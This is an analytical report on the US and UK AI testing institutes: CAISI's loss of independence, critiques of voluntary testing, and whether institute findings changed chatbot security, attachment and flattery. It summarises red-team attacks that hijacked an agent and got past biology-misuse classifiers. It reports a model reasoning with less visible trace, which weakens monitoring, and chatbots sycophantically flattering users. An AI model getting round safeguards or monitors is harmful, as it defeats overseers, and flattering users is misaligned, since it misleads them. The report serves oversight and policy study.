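CAISI has lost much more of its independence than AISI. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports on the models it reviewed while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process to measure models' hacking ability. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments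 with developers and researchers.

Politicians of both parties objected to the pause. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the Republican senator asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". Khanna asked in August why the White House had blocked the reports. CAISI and AISI did release their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, but the pause had not ended by November.

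The administration's own AI Action Plan of 2025 told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cites reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer include such findings. If so, the American government has stopped publishing the only work CAISI was known to do on whether models are honest with users. The government has not given a reason. Diplomacy with China or a general wish for secrecy seems more likely than pressure from American AI companies, because the findings made those companies look better by comparison.

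The centre's leadership has been unstable too. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job in April 2026 after four days. Khanna writes that many people blame the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The suspected problem in Burns's case was the government's grudge against one company, though former employees of AI companies may also be too friendly to them. An evaluator who might lose the job for seeming friendly to Anthropic would find it hard to publish a result that favoured Claude.

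In October the administration planned to have three senior officials of the centre report to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told ABC News that this could lead the government to alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's.

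A month earlier, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* had reported that the government still had not released its voluntary testing framework. In November the administration refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them under freedom of information law, although the two sides had reached an agreement in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

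Congress could make the centre harder to redirect. In June the US House science committee advanced a bill to establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Legal status alone would not guarantee a right to publish, so the bill would have to include that right for outsiders to benefit.

### Voluntary testing and its critics

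The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, has made the most sustained case against voluntary testing. It interviewed dozens of people who work on AI evaluation, and its *Safety first?* (2024) argues that the practice suits companies better than the public. Companies can choose which version of a model an institute tests and may later sell a different one, a risk the organisation calls "bait-and-switch". Testers usually work through an API and cannot examine the training data. A model that passes every laboratory test may still harm people once it is part of a product they use every day.

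The organisation wanted AISI and other regulators to have powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to block releases that seemed too dangerous. It noted that such regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year and suggested a levy on the industry. In a further report in July 2026, it called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and step in when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

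One of the organisation's 2024 complaints, that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI early access to their latest models, is out of date. Haven found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given such access by June 2024, and the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. In 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI was already testing leading companies' recent models before release, without a law requiring it.

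The complaint about versions remains strong, especially for personas. A model's knowledge of chemistry probably changes little between a late snapshot and launch, but a new system prompt can change its manner within hours. The complaint about laboratory tests is a good argument for trials like AISI's, which measure people as well as models.

The institutes reply that companies show more to a partner than they would to an inspector. AISI claimed on its 2024 page that close collaboration gives it "privileged access to their development approaches" and lets it support the companies' safety decisions. A law can require a company to deliver a model by a certain date, but it can't easily make engineers explain which parts of their training worry them. In 2026 AISI described stress-testing the internal monitors that leading companies use to watch their own AI systems. A regulator might have needed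 years to learn that those monitors existed and what to ask about them. Developers' willingness to give CAISI models without safeguards supports the same argument.

But this evidence comes from security work, which also benefits the company. It gets free help from people with secret knowledge of weapons and hacking, and it can say that the government tested its model. A trial of users' attachment to a model offers the company much less, and an awkward finding could harm it legally and commercially. So far, trust has led Google DeepMind and Microsoft to announce an interest in emotional and social effects, but no state institute has published a trial on either company's customers.

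A state body can also compel companies to do some things without losing their trust. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of medicines, where drug companies help regulators decide what a clinical trial should measure, but the regulators decide whether the drug goes on sale. Parliament could leave most chatbot testing voluntary and give AISI a narrow power to demand the results of any experiment in which a company varied a chatbot's persona. AISI would then get information that companies have not shared voluntarily, without having to approve every release.

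Such a power might backfire if it covered only studies that companies had already done. A company that knew it would have to hand over a study of loneliness could avoid doing one. The EU's law avoids this problem for systemic risks by requiring developers to carry out evaluations. A British law on attachment would need a similar duty, and someone would have to decide the required trial's size, length and measures of wellbeing. AISI's own trial would be an obvious starting point.

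## Whether the findings have changed what companies do

Without a power to compel companies, AISI can change a chatbot's behaviour only by convincing the company that makes it, or by convincing someone who can give that company orders. Companies alter their models all the time, so a change that follows a study may owe nothing to it. Four tests help to decide whether an institute's finding deserves the credit:

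1. The finding came before the change.
2. The company cites the finding, or someone told the company about it.
3. The change matches the remedy that the finding implies.
4. No stronger cause explains the change.

A finding can't have caused a change that a company made before learning of it. But institutes sometimes share results privately long before publishing them, so a publication date doesn't show when a company learned of a result. A company can also cite a finding to justify a decision that managers had already made. The fourth test is the hardest to apply, because several causes may have contributed and nobody can know what companies would have done in 2025 without the lawsuits.

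### Security flaws that the institutes reported privately

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user, passes all four tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two previously unknown flaws that CAISI found in the summer of 2025. An attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access in that session, and to pose as the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's experts at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then got past those protections by also hijacking the agent. The complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

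AISI's work with OpenAI took longer. From May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people misuse biology. AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again, with meetings roughly every week until GPT-5 came out in August. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers, the separate models that screen conversations. By the end, finding an attack that beat the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one.

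AISI can take credit for particular fixes but not for the whole improvement, because OpenAI's other testing campaigns took more than 5,000 hours. OpenAI had also given AISI access that no criminal would have, such as to the private reasoning of its monitoring models, and had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. It acknowledged that some of the flaws would have been much harder for outsiders to find, so a few of the fixes may have addressed flaws that nobody was about to exploit.

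Anthropic published a similar account on the same day in September 2025. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that guard Claude, before and after release. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found and used others to make the classifiers better at recognising disguised requests. In one case it redesigned the structure of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only one attack of that type. The redesign is better evidence of influence than the patches, since a company is unlikely to rebuild a defence merely to maintain good relations with its testers.

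A mention in a system card, the document a company publishes about a model's tests and risks, is weaker evidence of change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on AISI's tests of whether people could still monitor the model by reading its reasoning. AISI found that the model could solve much harder mathematics problems than its predecessor without writing out any reasoning, and that it had more control over the reasoning it did write. In long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80 percent of the summaries of its reasoning were missing. The section mentions no fix that followed from these results. OpenAI's own tests had also shown that the model was harder to monitor, so a fix would not clearly have been a response to AISI's findings.

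Security findings are easy for companies to act on because the company and the institute want the same result. Customers don't notice when a company fixes a vulnerability, and rivals can't win them over by leaving one unfixed. Engineers can also reproduce the flaw, repair it and quickly test it again. A finding that a friendly persona makes people slightly sadder to lose a chatbot doesn't give engineers a similar fault to repair, and customers would immediately notice the obvious remedy, a less friendly persona.

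### Attachment and flattery in company documents

No company appears to have credited a product change to AISI's research on attachment, flattery or persuasion. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company would test every new model for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. It credited more than 170 clinicians and OpenAI's own earlier research, but did not mention AISI. The parts of the GPT-6 Astra card on emotional reliance and on teenagers don't cite AISI either.

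Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly includes AISI's tests under hacking and alignment, while its section on mental health draws on the company's own policy experts.

Both companies name AISI where it tested their models, so a general reluctance to share credit probably doesn't explain the omission. But a company defending lawsuits has a reason not to cite evidence that chatbots harm people, and an engineer who gets an idea from a paper doesn't have to say so in a system card. AISI wrote in December 2025 that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The companionship trial had ended in June, so OpenAI could have heard about it months before the public did, though there is no evidence of this.

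OpenAI's tests are also quite different from AISI's trial. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of replies in deliberately difficult conversations that did not break the company's rules on emotional dependence. The share rose from 50.7 percent for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6 percent for the October version, as judged by another language model. By 2026 OpenAI was also using simulated users who react to the model's replies, and it counted every reply in the conversation instead of only the last. This is a better test, because a model that behaves well at first may behave badly later in the conversation. But no real person takes part, so the test can't show whether people become less attached.

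The blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint in *GPT 5.5*. He says OpenAI's mental health tests measure only whether the model violated a policy, not whether its response helped or harmed the user. OpenAI did ask clinicians to compare the new model's replies with GPT-4o's, and they found 42 percent fewer undesirable replies from the new model in conversations that suggested emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time across the sensitive subjects they reviewed.

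The remedies differ as well. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment, or 150,000 people for every 100 million users. It trained the model to notice these users and encourage them to spend time with other people. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found small effects spread across ordinary users, which implies making the persona less warm for everyone.

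In OpenAI's own example of a good reply, a user says he prefers talking to AI, and the model tells him "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me" before recommending human company. Under the trial's definition, however, a chatbot that claims to be glad is seeking a relationship.

One change at Anthropic comes closer to AISI's remedy. Opus 5 is less likely than Opus 4.8 to tell people in suicidal distress that it will always be available to them. Anthropic counts this as an improvement because it thinks the promise misrepresents what Claude can do and that leaving it out may nudge people towards other help. The change came after AISI published its trial, and it makes the model less of a companion. But it concerns people in crisis, whom the trial did not study, and Anthropic's experts had their own reasons for wanting it.

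Dubois and colleagues recommended in February 2026 that, to reduce flattery, developers have a model turn the user's opinion into a question before answering it. No company has announced that it does this. That spring, Anthropic halved the rate of sycophancy in Claude's relationship advice, but it chose that subject by studying its own users' conversations, and it changed the training data instead of rewriting users' messages.

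*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) is a useful check on whether the problem has gone away. Parikh asked 106 models to confirm everyday choices, such as what to call a cat. Many recent models endorsed a choice less often when the user fished for agreement by ending with "right?" than when the user asked a neutral question. But when the user first mentioned having settled on an option, 105 of the 106 models endorsed it more often, by 24 percentage points on average.

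AISI had described much the same weakness eight months earlier. Parikh ran the models without a system prompt, so the results don't show whether any company has added AISI's suggested instructions to its own app. They do suggest that companies have not trained the habit out of the models. AISI's paper can't have caused the wariness about "right?", because GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, already showed it.

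The best candidate for a company change prompted by AISI's persuasion research is Google DeepMind's decision in September 2025 to add harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. AISI had released its large persuasion experiment two months earlier. However, Google DeepMind said the addition came from its own research on manipulation, and two months is a short time for a large company to read a paper and rewrite a safety framework. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 includes tests of whether the model could run an influence campaign by itself, whereas AISI measured how far people changed their minds.

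### Five changes with other likely causes

The table applies the four tests to the best-known recent changes in how chatbots treat their users. The second column gives the reason the company or government offered for each change.

| Change | Stated reason | AISI finding came first? | AISI cited? | Matches AISI's remedy? | Stronger cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The model had become too flattering | No | None known | Yes | Users' complaints |
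| OpenAI replaces GPT-4o in August 2025 and retires it in February 2026 | A better model, then low use | Only before the retirement | None known | Partly | Normal replacement of old models |
| OpenAI adds tests for emotional reliance, October 2025 | Better support for people in distress | Not publicly | None known | Partly | Its own research, then lawsuits |
| Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s, October 2025 | Press reports and regulators' questions | No | None known | No | Lawsuits and regulators |
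| California passes its companion chatbot law, October 2025 | Protecting children | Only a 2024 study of public opinion | None known | Only on disclosure | Deaths of teenagers |

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days of releasing it, after users posted examples of absurd praise. The company said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Gausen gave nearly the same warning about training on short-term preferences in her talk that December. OpenAI had therefore reached AISI's diagnosis through a failure in its own product, eight months before AISI presented it in public.

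In August 2025 users pushed the company in the opposite direction after it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which reportedly had a colder, less flattering manner. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how De Freitas and his colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and Replika from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. The share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20 to 33 percent. About 15 percent of the posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". Reddit users aren't typical customers, and some of the negative posts may have been about GPT-5's mistakes rather than its manner.

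OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and made GPT-5 warmer on 15 August. When it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February, it said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. The retirement is the only company action in the table that came after AISI published its trial. But companies routinely retire old models that few people use, and nothing suggests the trial affected the date.

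The protest also supports AISI's research. Participants in the companionship trial took weeks to start liking the emotionally cool chatbots, but OpenAI gave in to its customers in about a week.

The new tests for emotional reliance have a more complicated history. OpenAI had already said in GPT-5's system card, published in early August 2025, that it was working on better ways to test how models respond to mental and emotional distress. Later that month, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died in April, sued the company. The FTC sent its orders in September, and OpenAI released the improved model on 3 October. Media Diversity Institute's *Growing Concerns of Link Between AI and Mental Health* reports that people filed seven more cases in November, four for wrongful death.

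The Raine lawsuit therefore didn't start the work, though it may well have sped it up. OpenAI's study with MIT had linked heavy use of ChatGPT with dependence that March and is a more likely origin than AISI's trial. The improvement may also look larger than it was, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. OpenAI had also just made that version warmer in response to the protest, so part of the gain may have come from correcting that change.

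Little evidence suggests that AISI's findings led Character.AI to restrict children's access. In December 2025, two months after the company announced the restriction, AISI published its study of Character.AI users during an outage. AISI's trials recruited only adults and varied the chatbot's persona, whereas Character.AI kept its personas and excluded children. The first lawsuit over a teenage user's suicide was filed in October 2024, and the company also mentioned questions from regulators.

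California's law requires companion chatbots to make clear that they are AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Users known to be minors must get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. The first requirement fits AISI's finding in September 2024 that most people wanted AI to make clear it wasn't human. But California already had a law from 2019 on bots that hide what they are to sell something or win votes, so its legislators could have had the idea without the British study.

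### A regulator that did change a persona

In the Replika case, a regulator clearly influenced a chatbot's persona. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority raised concerns directly with Replika's maker about the risks to minors, and the company then abruptly removed the chatbot's erotic role play. No other cause looks as strong. The change did not exactly match the regulator's concerns, because the company also removed the feature for adults outside Italy. The share of negative posts on the Replika forum rose from 13 to 38 percent, a larger increase than OpenAI faced over GPT-5. Italy fined the company 5 million euros in 2025, and the app remains banned there.

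The Italian authority did not need a month-long trial because it had legal powers. AISI's findings will probably have a comparable effect only through legislators, regulators or courts.

### Legislators, courts and other researchers

The clearest documented use of AISI's work in chatbot policy comes from Virginia. In 2026 the state legislature asked its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) to study two chatbot bills. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026) cites AISI's finding that about a third of respondents had used AI for emotional support, alongside a Pew survey in which 14 percent of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. JCOTS recommended bringing legislation back, with rules on design features rather than on what chatbots may discuss.

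AISI contributed little to that recommendation. JCOTS used the survey to show that many people turn to chatbots for support, which the Pew figures also showed. The companionship trial was more relevant, because JCOTS was concerned about design features that make chatbots seem human. But the JCOTS executive summary does not mention the trial, and says there is little evidence of a general causal link between such features and emotional harm. Legislators who wanted proof of harm might have found the trial disappointing anyway, since it found more attachment but no measurable damage to emotional health.

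AISI's research also leaves out minors, the group legislators worry about most. According to JCOTS, ten of the chatbot bills that states passed in 2026 had specific provisions for minors. For ethical reasons, AISI recruited only adults for its trials of attachment and advice, so a legislator who cited them to support a rule for 14-year-olds would be guessing that the results apply to that age group.

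In Britain, no chatbot law, regulation or ministerial decision is known to be based on AISI's research into attachment or flattery. The nearest thing is Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*, which summarises the study of flattery for readers interested in science and politics. It correctly repeats the practical advice to ask questions instead of making statements, but it misreports the size of the effect. It gives a 24 percent reduction in "agreement bias", whereas Dubois and colleagues reported a gap of 24 percentage points. A fall from 60 to 36 percent, for example, is 24 points but a reduction of 40 percent.

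Courts need evidence about the product that the plaintiff used. The lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Proof of that would matter far more to a jury than an experiment on a version of Llama that no company sold. An expert witness might still use AISI's trial to support the general claim that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment, though no judgment is known to have relied on it.

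Other researchers have taken up the work more readily. Parikh used the results of Dubois and colleagues to predict that models would agree more with a statement ending in "right?" than with a neutral question, but found that many of the newest models do the opposite. The test follows a design by other researchers, so AISI contributed the hypothesis. This kind of influence is real but hard to trace, because an engineer who adopts Parikh's test, which costs about a dollar per model, may never have heard of AISI.

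### The institutes' own account and the sceptics' reply

The institutes' public claims about their influence concern security. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, its work with the companies is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers strengthen their systems. NIST wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had described "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's research. Anthropic said that the two institutes had "materially improved the security of our systems".

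AISI claims fairly little credit even on security, since its Frontier AI Trends Report attributed strong safeguards mainly to the companies' own efforts. If that's right, an institute can show a company where its safeguards need work, but can't do much if the company is unwilling to improve them.

Sceptics point out that the companies gain from these stories. When OpenAI promised in 2024 to share models early with the American institute, Schwartz, in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI*, noted that a government agency's approval would help the company win trust. He also warned that OpenAI's lobbying for favourable rules could defeat the institute's purpose. The accounts of September 2025 partly fit this worry. The companies decided which fixes to describe, the institutes cited the companies' posts as evidence, and nobody published a list of recommendations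 the companies had rejected.

JCOTS draws a harsher lesson from social media, where it found companies' voluntary commitments largely ineffective at addressing harms. The institutes can fairly answer that their findings have led to actual changes, including a fix within one business day. That answer holds for hijacked agents and biological misuse, but not for attachment, where neither institute has named a product that a company changed because of its findings.

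AISI could make its influence easier to judge without new legal powers. Britain's air accident investigators can't order airlines or manufacturers to change anything either, but they address safety recommendations to named organisations and publish the responses. If AISI had sent its recommendation on flattery to each large developer in February 2026 and published the replies, readers would now know which companies had tried it, which had refused and what reasons they gave.
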